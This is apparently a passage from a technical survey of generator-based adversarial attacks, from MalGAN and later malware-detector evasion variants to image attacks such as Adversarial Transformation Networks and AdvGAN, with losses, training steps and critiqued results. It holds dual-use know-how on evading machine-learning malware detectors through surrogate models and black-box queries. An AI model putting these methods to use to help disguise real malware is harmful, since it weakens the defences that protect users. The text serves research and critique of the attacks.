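In February 2017, Hu and Tan's *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* introduced MalGAN, an attack that starts from existing malware instead of random numbers. MalGAN trains a generator to disguise the malware from a detector that the attacker can query but not inspect.

MalGAN represents each program by the application programming interfaces (APIs) it calls, rather than working on the program directly. APIs are functions that a program uses to request something from the operating system, such as writing a file. For a list of $M$ APIs, this representation is a vector $m$ of $M$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each API the program calls.

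The generator takes in $m$ and a vector $z$ of random numbers between 0 and 1. The random part lets it produce many different disguises for the same program. Its last layer returns a vector $o$ of $M$ numbers between 0 and 1. MalGAN rounds each to 0 or 1, using 0.5 as the threshold, to get a binary vector $o'$, and combines this with the original:

$$m' = m \;|\; o'.$$

The bar stands for OR, applied position by position, so a feature is present in $m'$ if the original had it or the generator added it. Like the attacks on PDF files and Android apps, MalGAN only adds features.

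The rounding step blocks the gradient, because a small change in $o$ usually leaves $o'$ exactly as it was. For training, Hu and Tan therefore replace $m'$ with a continuous stand-in,

$$G_{\theta_g}(m,z)=\max(m,o),$$

where $\theta_g$ are the generator's weights and the maximum is again taken position by position.

Suppose there are five features, with $m=(1,0,1,0,0)$ and $o=(0.2,\,0.9,\,0.4,\,0.1,\,0.7)$. Rounding gives $o'=(0,1,0,0,1)$, so the altered vector is $m'=(1,1,1,0,1)$, with the second and fifth features added. The stand-in is $(1,\,0.9,\,1,\,0.1,\,0.7)$. The gradient passes only through positions 2, 4 and 5, where the stand-in is the generator's output, because positions 1 and 3 equal 1 whatever the generator does.

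The fourth feature gets a gradient even though the generator did not add it this time. If the fourth feature makes a program look benign, training will push its value up from 0.1, and once the value exceeds 0.5, the generator will add the feature. If the fifth feature makes a program look malicious, training will push its value down from 0.7 until the generator leaves it out.

### Training against a detector's answers

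The gradient has to come from somewhere, and the target returns only a label. MalGAN therefore trains a surrogate alongside the generator, which Hu and Tan call the substitute detector. It is a neural network with weights $\theta_d$, and it returns the probability $D_{\theta_d}(x)$ that a vector $x$ is malware. Its loss is

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x\in BB_{Benign}}\log\big(1-D_{\theta_d}(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{x\in BB_{Malware}}\log D_{\theta_d}(x).$$

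$BB$ stands for "black box". $BB_{Benign}$ contains the vectors that the target labelled benign, and $BB_{Malware}$ those it labelled malicious. The true labels are not used, because the surrogate only has to reproduce the target's labels, including the wrong ones.

The generator's loss is

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}_{m\in S_{Malware},\,z}\,\log D_{\theta_d}\big(G_{\theta_g}(m,z)\big),$$

where $S_{Malware}$ is the attacker's collection of real malware. The generator lowers this loss by producing vectors that the surrogate considers benign. Training repeats these steps:

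1. Take a batch of malware and generate an altered version of each vector.
2. Take a batch of benign programs.
3. Send both batches to the target and record its labels.
4. Move the surrogate's weights one step down the gradient of $L_D$.
5. Move the generator's weights one step down the gradient of $L_G$.

The target labels the generator's latest output in every round, so these labels correct the surrogate's errors where the generator has begun to exploit them. A small mismatch remains because the target labels the rounded vector, while the generator's gradient comes from the surrogate's output on the unrounded one.

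### Results against six detectors

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs from a file-sharing website, about 30% of them malicious, and described each by 160 API features. They trained six detectors, the last of which takes a vote among the other five. In one experiment, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same 80% of the programs. In the other, each had its own 40%. The remaining 20% served as the test set in both. The table gives the share of malware in the test set that each detector caught:

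| Detector | Unaltered malware | MalGAN, shared training data | MalGAN, separate training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 2.11% |
| SVM | 93.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The figures for unaltered malware come from the experiment with shared data, and those from the other experiment differ by at most about two points. Hu and Tan suggest that the random forest and the decision tree resisted the attack slightly better because they are built so differently from the surrogate, a neural network.

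For comparison, Hu and Tan ran the gradient attack by Grosse and colleagues against the random forest through a surrogate. The forest still caught 90.96% of the altered malware in the test set. They then retrained the surrogate on the altered programs at every step, using the forest's labels. Detection fell to 46.18% on the training set but only to 90.12% on the test set, so the surrogate had learned how the forest treated the training programs and little that applied to new ones.

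Hu and Tan attribute the difference to the generator, a neural network that can learn more complex changes than a gradient attack can find. The stopping rule may also have contributed, because the gradient attack stops changing a program once it is classified as benign. Hu and Tan don't specify whether the surrogate made that classification. If it did, the attack stopped just past the surrogate's boundary, and Liu and colleagues had found that the smallest changes almost never transfer between image classifiers. MalGAN's loss continues to fall as the generator lowers the surrogate's score well past that point.

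The paper also compares MalGAN's near-total success with the lower rates that Grosse and colleagues reported for an attack with full access to the detector. The comparison means little because their attack could make only a few additions, all to an app's manifest, whereas MalGAN can add any number of its 160 features.

### Ten rounds of retraining

Hu and Tan also tested whether adversarial training could protect the random forest. After retraining, the forest detected 100% of MalGAN's examples in both the training and test sets. They then retrained MalGAN against the new forest, and detection fell to 0% within one epoch (one pass through the data). They repeated the exchange ten times with the same result.

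They concluded that detectors based on machine learning can hardly work against such an attacker, who can retrain far faster than an antivirus company can collect and label new samples. The experiment is too narrow to support such a broad claim. It used one type of detector with 160 features, and the defender trained only on examples from the previous version of the generator. Whoever moved last won every time, as one would expect when each side adapts completely to the other's last move. Mądry and colleagues later trained image classifiers against fresh attacks at every training step, and those classifiers kept part of their accuracy against new attacks.

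### Whether MalGAN is a GAN

MalGAN's resemblance to a GAN is clearer if $b(x)=1-D_{\theta_d}(x)$ denotes the surrogate's probability that $x$ is benign. The generator's loss is then the average of $\log(1-b(G(m,z)))$, which is the generator's term in the original GAN formula with "benign" in place of "real". If the target labelled every benign program benign and every generated vector malicious, $L_D$ would also be the original discriminator's objective with the sign reversed. As in a GAN, the generator can get a weak gradient early in training.

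MalGAN labels generated samples differently from a standard GAN. A standard GAN always labels them fake, however convincing they are, and trains its discriminator to tell them from real data. In MalGAN, a generated vector that the target classifies as benign goes into $BB_{Benign}$, and the surrogate learns to classify it as benign too. The two networks' objectives therefore conflict less as the generator improves. Hu and Tan write that the generator and the surrogate "work together" to attack the target.

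MalGAN also has a different aim. It rewards a vector for resembling those of real benign programs only as far as the target detector checks for this. Hu and Tan present it as an advantage that the generator can move its examples far away from the detector's training data. The mimicry term that Biggio and colleagues added in 2013 had the opposite purpose, which was to keep their samples close to benign files.

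The retraining experiments suggest how far apart the generated and real data were. A random forest trained on MalGAN's examples caught all of them, but one trained on DeepDGA's names and those of ten other algorithms still missed about half. The two tasks are very different, and MalGAN has to keep all of a program's original features, so it could never match benign programs exactly. Still, only DeepDGA's results fit what one would expect from a GAN, which is trained to generate data that resembles real data.

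MalGAN is an attack generator trained jointly with a surrogate. Its alternating training steps and loss functions come from GANs, but it has no discriminator in the usual sense. Hu and Tan are therefore right to claim only that GANs "inspired" their learning algorithm.

Later designs vary on this point. According to Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, the discriminator of GAPGAN, a malware attack from 2020, also imitates the target. Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, kept MalGAN's surrogate and added a second network that learns to separate benign programs from generated vectors, whatever the target says about them. The second network is a true discriminator. The two losses are

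$$L_{D_1}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{BB_{Benign}}\big[D_1(x)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{BB_{Malware}}\big[(D_1(x)-1)^2\big],$$

$$L_{D_2}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{S_{Benign}}\big[D_2(x)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{G_{Adversarial}}\big[(D_2(x)-1)^2\big],$$

where $D_1$ is the surrogate and $D_2$ the discriminator. The formulas are identical except for where the labels come from. In the first, the target decides which vectors count as benign. In the second, only the programs in the attacker's benign collection do, and every generated vector counts as malware. Hoang and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight.

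### What the attacker has to know

Hu and Tan call MalGAN a black-box attack, but they assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses. They argue that an attacker could learn this by sending the detector suitable test programs. Such tests might reveal that a detector uses API calls, but not easily the exact 160 that MalGAN and its targets shared in the experiments. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls some of MalGAN's assumptions unrealistic and doubts that success against API features reveals much about real malware detectors.

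The attack also needs many labels. In the experiment with shared data, MalGAN trained on about 108,000 programs, of which about 32,400 were malicious. If each epoch covers every malicious program once, the target detector has to label about 32,400 new vectors per epoch. Against the random forest, detection came close to zero at around the 40th epoch, after roughly 1.3 million labels. The surrogate attack by Papernot and colleagues used at most 6,400. An attacker with a copy of the detector can obtain 1.3 million labels, but the operator of an online service would probably notice that many queries.

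Kawai and colleagues corrected some of these assumptions in *Improved MalGAN* (2019). According to Louthánová and colleagues, Kawai's team gave the attacker and the detector different API lists and trained MalGAN on a single malware sample instead of many. The 2021 survey adds that they ran the detector as a separate program and passed only its verdicts to MalGAN.

A blog post, *Notes on the paper "Improved MalGAN"*, gives more detail, though second-hand. The detectors trained on 36,265 malicious and 26,127 benign files, while MalGAN had one malicious file and 44 benign ones. In each epoch, the generator produced 200 variants for the detector to label. Evasion became easier as the number of API features grew, and a random forest was harder to evade than a neural network. But the variants called far more APIs than the original malware, which Kawai and colleagues considered unrealistic. They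 changed the generator's loss to penalize distance from the original, giving this penalty a weight of 0.05 and the evasion term 0.95. The penalty reduced the number of APIs to about 250 by the 30th epoch but made training less stable.

Training on one sample is more realistic, because a malware author mainly wants to disguise one program. But it gives up much of the advantage of using a generator, because a network trained on a single program can't be expected to work on others. The attacker has to train again for each new program, much as a gradient attack starts again for each image.

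Neither version shows that an altered program would still run. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) classes both as feature-space attacks, which change the detector's description of a program rather than the program itself. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) notes that nobody had built real PDF files from MalGAN's vectors, but counts the attack as realizable because it only adds features. That argument is reasonable for a detector that checks whether an item is present, but Hu and Tan did not demonstrate it, because they tested only vectors.

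### Later tests of MalGAN

Other researchers have had much less success with MalGAN. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* describes a re-implementation that uses Hu and Tan's network design. On the DREBIN dataset, reduced to 500 features, none of the altered apps evaded the detector. On a small set of 398 Android apps described by their permissions, 77% did. The gradient attack of Grosse and colleagues reached 33% on DREBIN and 100% on the small set.

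MalGAN also altered far more features per app than the gradient attack did, with 227 compared with about 2 on DREBIN, and 164 compared with about 14 on the smaller set. The researchers point out that the original method has no way to limit this number. Their test was harder than Hu and Tan's in one respect, since they seem to have trained MalGAN against one neural network and then tested its output on a larger one. MalGAN may therefore have failed on DREBIN partly because its output did not transfer to the larger network.

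Hoang and colleagues compared MalGAN with their own design. They used 20,000 Windows programs, 70% of them malicious, and again 160 API features, recorded while the programs ran in a sandbox. The table shows how much of the altered malware each detector caught. AdaBoost and gradient boosting both combine many simple classifiers, usually small decision trees. For the last column, Hoang and colleagues retrained five of the detectors until they caught everything, then retrained MalGAN.

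| Detector | MalGAN | Mal-D2GAN | MalGAN, after retraining on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 31.80% | 2.38% | 16.96% |
| Linear model | 0.43% | 0.10% | not tested |
| Decision tree | 6.33% | 0.10% | 36.90% |
| SVM | 5.20% | 0.00% | not tested |
| Neural network | 37.15% | 0.18% | not tested |
| AdaBoost | 15.93% | 0.00% | 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 51.33% | 0.18% | 43.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.31% | 0.16% | 87.29% |

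MalGAN still got most of the malware past six of the eight detectors, but it came close to the original results only against the linear model. The neural network caught 37% of the altered malware, whereas Hu and Tan had reported 0%. This casts doubt on their explanation that detectors built like the surrogate are the easiest to fool. After the detectors were retrained, MalGAN no longer brought detection back to zero.

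These results don't show that the original ones were wrong, because a short training run could explain much of the gap. Hoang and colleagues used about a ninth as many programs as Hu and Tan, and trained for 20 epochs and retrained for 5, while Hu and Tan's training curve took about 40 epochs to level off. People who propose a new method also have little reason to tune the old one.

For the same reason, Mal-D2GAN's success does not prove that MalGAN lacked a discriminator. Hoang and colleagues also changed the loss function and used a deeper generator. In their tests, the random forest caught 20.59% of the samples from Mal-LSGAN, an earlier variant with a similar loss and no discriminator. This suggests that the discriminator helped. But the linear model caught 21.03% of Mal-LSGAN's samples, a higher rate than for plain MalGAN, so the comparison is inconclusive.

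### What MalGAN took from image research

MalGAN's goal and its surrogate model have precedents in work that began with images, which Hu and Tan cite. Their account of adversarial examples begins with the altered images of Szegedy and colleagues, then covers the gradient method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, the saliency maps of Papernot and colleagues, and the Android attack by Grosse and colleagues. For attacks without access to the model, Hu and Tan cite the surrogate models of Papernot and colleagues and the transfer experiments of Liu and colleagues.

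MalGAN takes its generator and training loop from GANs. Hu and Tan cite the original GAN paper as their inspiration, along with two papers on generating realistic images, one of which introduced the conditional GAN. MalGAN's generator works similarly to a conditional GAN's, with the malware vector as the condition. Hu and Tan blamed their jagged detection curve on the instability of GAN training and cited three papers on how to reduce it.

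They took the problem from computer security, but apparently not the methods. Their security references include older papers on detecting malware and recent ones on defending against adversarial examples. They do not cite the spam attacks of 2004 and 2005 or the gradient attack on PDF detectors by Biggio and colleagues, although the PDF attack, like theirs, only added features and worked through a surrogate. They also do not cite DeepDGA, which had used a GAN against a security classifier four months earlier.

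## Generators that attack image classifiers, 2017–2018

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

In March 2017, a month after MalGAN appeared, Baluja and Fischer (2017), two researchers at Google, described an attack generator for images in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. They trained a network to take in any image and return one that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. They did not cite MalGAN, and they did not use a discriminator. They compared their method to style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The first style-transfer method ran gradient descent on the pixels of each photograph, and a later one trained a network to produce the result in a single forward pass. Baluja and Fischer likewise trained a network to replace the gradient computations that earlier attacks ran on each image.

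Their generator $g_\varphi$ trains against a fixed classifier $f$ to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\sum_i \Big[\beta\, L_X\big(g_\varphi(x_i),\,x_i\big)+L_Y\big(f(g_\varphi(x_i)),\,f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

$L_X$ is the distance between the altered image and the original. $L_Y$ is the distance between the classifier's output on the altered image and the output the attacker wants. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. With $L_X$ alone, the generator would learn to copy its input.

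The attacker could ask for an output that puts all the probability on the target class $t$. Baluja and Fischer asked for less. Their "reranking" function starts from the classifier's output $y$ on the original image, changes only the target's entry, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

$$r_\alpha(y,t)_k \;\propto\; \begin{cases}\alpha\cdot\max y & \text{if } k=t,\\ y_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

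Baluja and Fischer set $\alpha$ to 1.5. Suppose a classifier gives a digit the probabilities 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the attacker wants it classified as a 7. The last entry becomes $1.5 \times 0.7 = 1.05$, and rescaling gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The 7 now ranks first, and the 3 still ranks above the 8. Baluja and Fischer expected the image to need less alteration if the other classes kept their order. The method requires no labelled images, because the desired output is calculated from the classifier's original output.

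They built two versions of the generator. One produces a change and adds it to the image. The other, which they call adversarial autoencoding, redraws the whole image from a compressed form of it, much as the autoencoder in DeepDGA did with domain names.

On MNIST, they trained a separate redrawing generator for each target digit and tried three network designs. With $\beta=0.010$, the classifier gave the chosen label for 62% to 69% of the altered digits, depending on the design. With $\beta=0.001$, it did so for 89% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals. When an attack succeeded, the classifier ranked the original label second more than 91% of the time, as intended.

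The altered digits rarely worked on other classifiers. One set of generators succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier they had trained against, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. The rate was only 15.7% even on the one that differed from the original classifier solely in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates on the two remaining ones to about 35% and 64%, or slightly more with a larger $\beta$. Liu and colleagues had also found that attacking several networks together made other networks more likely to assign the attacker's chosen label.

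For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, one of the best classifiers of the time, with four target classes. Training a generator took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen label on 1,000 test images, with the range across network designs:

| Target class | Generators that add a change | Generators that redraw the image |
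|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 66.0–79.9% | 56.6–83.0% |
| Soccer ball | 56.5–78.8% | 61.4–92.1% |
| Volcano | 0.0–0.2% | 87.3–91.1% |
| Zebra | 43.2–85.6% | 79.1–88.2% |

The complete failure on "volcano" is odd, because Baluja and Fischer had used that class to choose their training settings.

The generators that add a change mostly learned to put nearly the same pattern on every image. One trained for "soccer ball" left a faint piece of a ball in the lower left corner. These patterns were in effect universal perturbations, which an attacker can reuse without the generator. The redrawing generators adapted to each image, but they blurred edges, and two of the three designs tended to leave checkerboard patterns. The loss set no firm limit on such damage, since a smaller $L_Y$ could offset a large $L_X$.

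### Learning from the target's scores

In August 2017, Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service*, proposed a generator for an attacker who sees only the probabilities that the target returns. For an untargeted attack, its loss is

$$\alpha\cdot\text{MSE}(x,x')-\big|p(x')-p(x)\big|,$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and $p$ is the target's list of probabilities. The generator thus learns to change the target's output a lot and the image only a little. As with Baluja and Fischer, a weight controls the size of the change, and there is no fixed budget.

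With the weight $\alpha$ set to 1, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 99.4% to 0.77%, the result reported in the abstract. With $\alpha=10$, the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time, and Hayes and Danezis write that with smaller weights the altered digits "look nothing like their source counterpart". With $\alpha=40$, the digits were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but the success rate was 54.7%. The generator did not need much data. In one test, training it on 600 digits instead of 60,000 raised the target's accuracy only from 12.2% to 12.8%.

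It is less clear how the generator learns without access to the target. Updating its weights requires a gradient that passes through the target, and the description of the training doesn't explain where that gradient comes from. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) groups the method with attacks that estimate the gradient numerically from the model's scores.

Hayes and Danezis also attacked a model they had trained on Amazon's service. After 280,000 queries, which cost $28, the generator reduced the model's accuracy from 91.8% to 61.3%. Papernot and colleagues had fooled an Amazon model on more than 95% of digits after 2,000 queries, using a gradient attack on a surrogate model, although they allowed large changes to the images. Hayes and Danezis attribute their weaker result to Amazon's use of logistic regression, which they call non-differentiable. This explanation doesn't hold,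 because logistic regression has a simple gradient.

### Scaling the change to fit the budget

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, criticised Baluja and Fischer for not fixing a bound on the change, and built one into the generator. They multiply the generator's output $G(x)$ by

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right)$$

before adding it to the image. If the largest value in the output is 25 and the $L_\infty$ budget is 10 brightness steps, this factor is 0.4, and every value shrinks to 40% of its size. An output already within the budget stays as it is. Because the scaling takes place during training too, the generator learns to make good use of the budget. A single extreme pixel would shrink the change everywhere else, so under the $L_\infty$ limit the generator learned to spread the change over the whole image.

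The loss no longer needs a term for the budget and only has to make the classifier fail. For untargeted attacks, the loss is $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true class. The logarithm divides each gradient by $H$, so images that the classifier already gets badly wrong have less influence on training.

Poursaeed and colleagues used the same kind of network for two tasks. Given an image, it produces a change for that image. Given one fixed pattern of random numbers, it always produces the same output, which training turns into a universal perturbation. The table compares these universal perturbations with those from the step-by-step algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues. It shows fooling rates on ImageNet, and the limits refer to pixel values from 0 to 255.

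| Network | Limit | Trained generator | Step-by-step algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | $L_2$, 2,000 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | $L_2$, 2,000 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-152 | $L_2$, 2,000 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | $L_\infty$, 10 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| VGG-19 | $L_\infty$, 10 | 80.1% | 77.8% |

The generator did better on every network except ResNet-152. It could also make universal patterns for a chosen class. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10, these made the Inception v3 network give the chosen label for 52.0% of images, averaged over ten randomly selected classes.

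Giving the generator the image as input raised that average to 89.1%. In untargeted attacks at the same budget, this generator fooled Inception v3 on 98.3% of images but VGG-16 on only 80.8%, less than the 83.7% for a single fixed pattern. A generator that takes the image as input could still produce that fixed pattern for every image, so the lower figure must come from imperfect training.

Producing a change for Inception v3 took 0.28 milliseconds per image. The attacks transferred between models better than Baluja and Fischer's had, but the new attacks were universal and untargeted. A pattern made for VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 89.6% of images and ResNet-152 on 52.2%. A pattern made for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%.

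The same approach worked on semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel of a street scene a label such as road, car or pedestrian. Poursaeed and colleagues chose one false map of labels and trained a universal pattern to make the network output that map for any scene. With a budget of 10, the network's labels matched the false map on 92.1% of pixels, compared with 91.0% for an earlier attack designed for segmentation.

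### AdvGAN's three losses

In January 2018, Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. It brought a discriminator, a second trained network, to attacks on image classifiers. They argued that limiting an attack only by a simple pixel distance does not directly encourage realistic images, and they added the discriminator to do so.

AdvGAN involves three networks. The generator $G$ takes in an image $x$ and returns a change $G(x)$. The target classifier $f$, whose weights stay fixed, classifies $x+G(x)$. The discriminator $D$ learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The full loss is

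$$L=L_{adv}+\alpha L_{GAN}+\beta L_{hinge},$$

and training looks for the generator that minimises it against the discriminator that maximises it. Only $L_{GAN}$ depends on the discriminator.

The first term is the loss for fooling the classifier into choosing the target class $t$. Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which reaches zero once the target class has the highest score. After that, the image affects only the other two terms, which train the generator to make the change smaller and less conspicuous.

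The second term is the GAN loss, with altered images in the place of generated ones:

$$L_{GAN}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big).$$

AdvGAN's generator starts from a real image instead of random numbers, so if it changed nothing, the discriminator couldn't distinguish its output from a real image. Minimizing $L_{GAN}$ therefore conflicts with minimizing $L_{adv}$. The discriminator's real images come from the same class as the original, so an altered 3 has to look like a real 3. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in $L_{GAN}$ with squared errors, which make GAN training more stable.

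The third term limits the size of the change:

$$L_{hinge}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\max\big(0,\;\|G(x)\|_2-c\big).$$

The hinge penalty is zero for any change shorter than $c$ and grows in proportion to the excess, whereas Baluja and Fischer's penalty pushes every change towards zero. The hinge penalty discourages changes longer than $c$ but does not rule them out. It also measures Euclidean length, while the experiments limit the change to any one pixel, to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. Some further step, such as clipping, presumably enforces those limits.

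Training the generator needs gradients from the target classifier, but the trained generator can run without access to that classifier. Xiao and colleagues called this setting "semi-whitebox". Baluja and Fischer's generators and those of Poursaeed and colleagues also work this way.

### Static and dynamic distillation

If the attacker cannot inspect the target, AdvGAN trains against a surrogate, which Xiao and colleagues call the distilled model. In the static version, the attacker sends a set of images to the target $b$ and trains the surrogate $f$ to reproduce the target's outputs. The attacker then freezes the surrogate and trains the generator against it. The surrogate was not trained on altered images, so its outputs on them may differ from the target's.

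Dynamic distillation trains the two together:

1. Train a first surrogate on the target's outputs for ordinary images.
2. Holding the surrogate fixed, train the generator and the discriminator with the full loss.
3. Send the generator's altered images to the target and record its outputs.
4. Holding the generator fixed, train the surrogate on the target's outputs for both the ordinary and the altered images.
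5. Go back to step 2, keeping all the weights.

In step 4, the surrogate minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x),b(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x+G(x)),\,b(x+G(x))\big),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy. The static version has only the first term. With the second, the target's outputs also correct the surrogate on altered images, as in MalGAN.

The table gives AdvGAN's success rates for targeted attacks. Models A, B and C are small networks for MNIST, and the two ResNets classify CIFAR-10.

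| Target | Gradients from the target | Surrogate, dynamic | Surrogate, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| Model B | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| Model C | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

On CIFAR-10, querying the target about altered images turned an attack that nearly always failed into one that usually worked. The low static rates fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that a chosen label rarely transfers between models. On MNIST, the gain depended on the target. The static attack already succeeded 87.3% of the time against Model C, which had the same design as the surrogate, so dynamic distillation added less than seven percentage points. Xiao and colleagues summarize the static results as 30% for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10, the lowest figure for each dataset.

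"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" states that AdvGAN's black-box attack does not depend on transferability. This overstates the difference from earlier surrogate attacks, because the generator's gradients still come from the surrogate and its images still have to fool a different model, the target. Dynamic distillation makes transfer much more likely by keeping the surrogate close to the target on the images the generator produces, but the attacker has to keep querying the target throughout training, as with MalGAN.

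### Speed

Xiao and colleagues measured how long three attacks took to make 1,000 adversarial examples. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation more than three hours, and AdvGAN less than 0.01 seconds.

These times exclude training the generator. If that took an hour, say, an attacker who saves 0.05 to 0.06 seconds per thousand images would have to attack at least 60 million images before AdvGAN became faster than FGSM overall. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer AdvGAN to FGSM. A better reason is that AdvGAN is far more reliable at making the classifier predict the class the attacker chose. Compared with the slow optimisation, AdvGAN would make up for an hour of training within the first thousand images.

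### What the discriminator adds

AdvGAN's main difference from the earlier image generators is its discriminator, and Xiao and colleagues tested what happens without it. On MNIST, with the same limit of 0.3, they trained generators with three different losses:

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 98.3% |
| No discriminator ($L_{adv}+L_{hinge}$) | 91.1% |
| No discriminator, and a plain $L_2$ penalty instead of the hinge | 86.2% |

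The third loss is similar to Baluja and Fischer's. By these figures, the discriminator adds about seven points and the hinge about five.

It is surprising that the discriminator helps fool the classifier, because it adds a demand that competes with $L_{adv}$ and would be expected to make the images more realistic but the attacks less successful. The extra gradient may steady the training, or the comparison may have been uneven. Xiao and colleagues write the two reduced losses without weights on their terms, although the full loss has two adjustable weights. Those weights matter a great deal in such generators. In Baluja and Fischer's experiments, changing $\beta$ alone raised one generator's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, a much larger effect than the one attributed to the discriminator.

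Poursaeed and colleagues, by contrast, report that combining their loss with a discriminator's led to "sub-optimal results", though they give no figures. Their generator shows that an attack can reach high success rates on ImageNet without a discriminator if the generator's design enforces the perturbation budget.

The discriminator was meant to make the altered images look realistic, and Xiao and colleagues tested this with people. They altered 100 ImageNet-compatible photographs, changing each pixel by at most 0.01, so that Inception v3 would give each one a random wrong label. Every attack succeeded. They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each original and its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 500 choices by 50 workers, the altered image won 49.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.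 Xiao and colleagues give a margin of 1.96 points, but a 95% margin for 500 independent choices would be about 4.4.

So people could hardly tell the images apart, if at all. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.01 is less than three brightness steps out of 255, and a change that small is almost invisible whatever its pattern. The panda image that FGSM altered to be classified as a gibbon had a similar limit, 0.007, and was made without a discriminator. Isolating the discriminator's effect would have required a third set of images from a generator trained without one, preferably with a limit large enough for the change to be visible.

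On MNIST, where the limit of 0.3 permits visible changes, Xiao and colleagues judged the results by eye and described the original digit as "somewhat highlighted" by the change. This is at least the kind of change one would expect a discriminator to encourage, since brighter strokes look more like handwriting than scattered grey specks do.

### AdvGAN against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on networks that had undergone one of three kinds of adversarial training. The first used FGSM examples. The second, called ensemble adversarial training, used FGSM examples made on both the network being trained and other networks. The third used examples from the iterative attack of Mądry and colleagues.

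The attacker in these tests does not know about the defence. The generator is trained against an undefended network, and its images are then tested on a defended network of the same design. The paper calls this setting semi-white-box, but the attacker has only the undefended network's parameters, so the attack on the defended network is a transfer attack.

| Networks | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner optimisation | AdvGAN |
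|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Models A and B | 1.6–9.0% | 3.0–4.6% | 5.6–8.0% |
| MNIST, Model C | 1.6–2.7% | 1.9–3.0% | 12.6–18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 14.3–29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 13.9–20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and defence. The exception was Model B with iterative training, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. AdvGAN's success rate against the defended networks was still at most 30%, and below 10% on Models A and B. If the rates count every wrong answer, they also include mistakes that the networks would have made without an attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of normal images wrong.

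Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN did better because its images are closer to real data. The choice of attacks for comparison may matter as much. Two of the three defences had trained the networks on FGSM examples, so they were best prepared for FGSM. The optimisation attack used a margin of $\kappa=0$, so its objective gave no reward for going past the undefended network's decision boundary, and Liu and colleagues had shown that such minimal changes hardly ever transfer. AdvGAN used the same margin, but its hinge term allows larger changes without penalty. A fairer comparison would have been with an iterative attack that used the whole perturbation budget and was made on the same undefended networks.

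These results also give little evidence about an attacker who knows the defence and trains a generator against the defended network. One experiment that comes closer used an adversarially trained MNIST network, which Mądry and colleagues had published and invited others to attack, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. AdvGAN came first among the black-box attacks reported at the time, with a score of 92.76%.

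This score is the accuracy that the defended network kept under attack, though the abstract's statement that AdvGAN "placed the first with 92.76% accuracy" can be misread as giving the attack's success rate. AdvGAN fooled the network on at most 7.24% of the digits, and won because the other attacks lowered its accuracy even less. The network that Mądry and colleagues described in their paper misclassified 1.2% of unaltered digits, so the attack itself probably accounts for about six of those percentage points.

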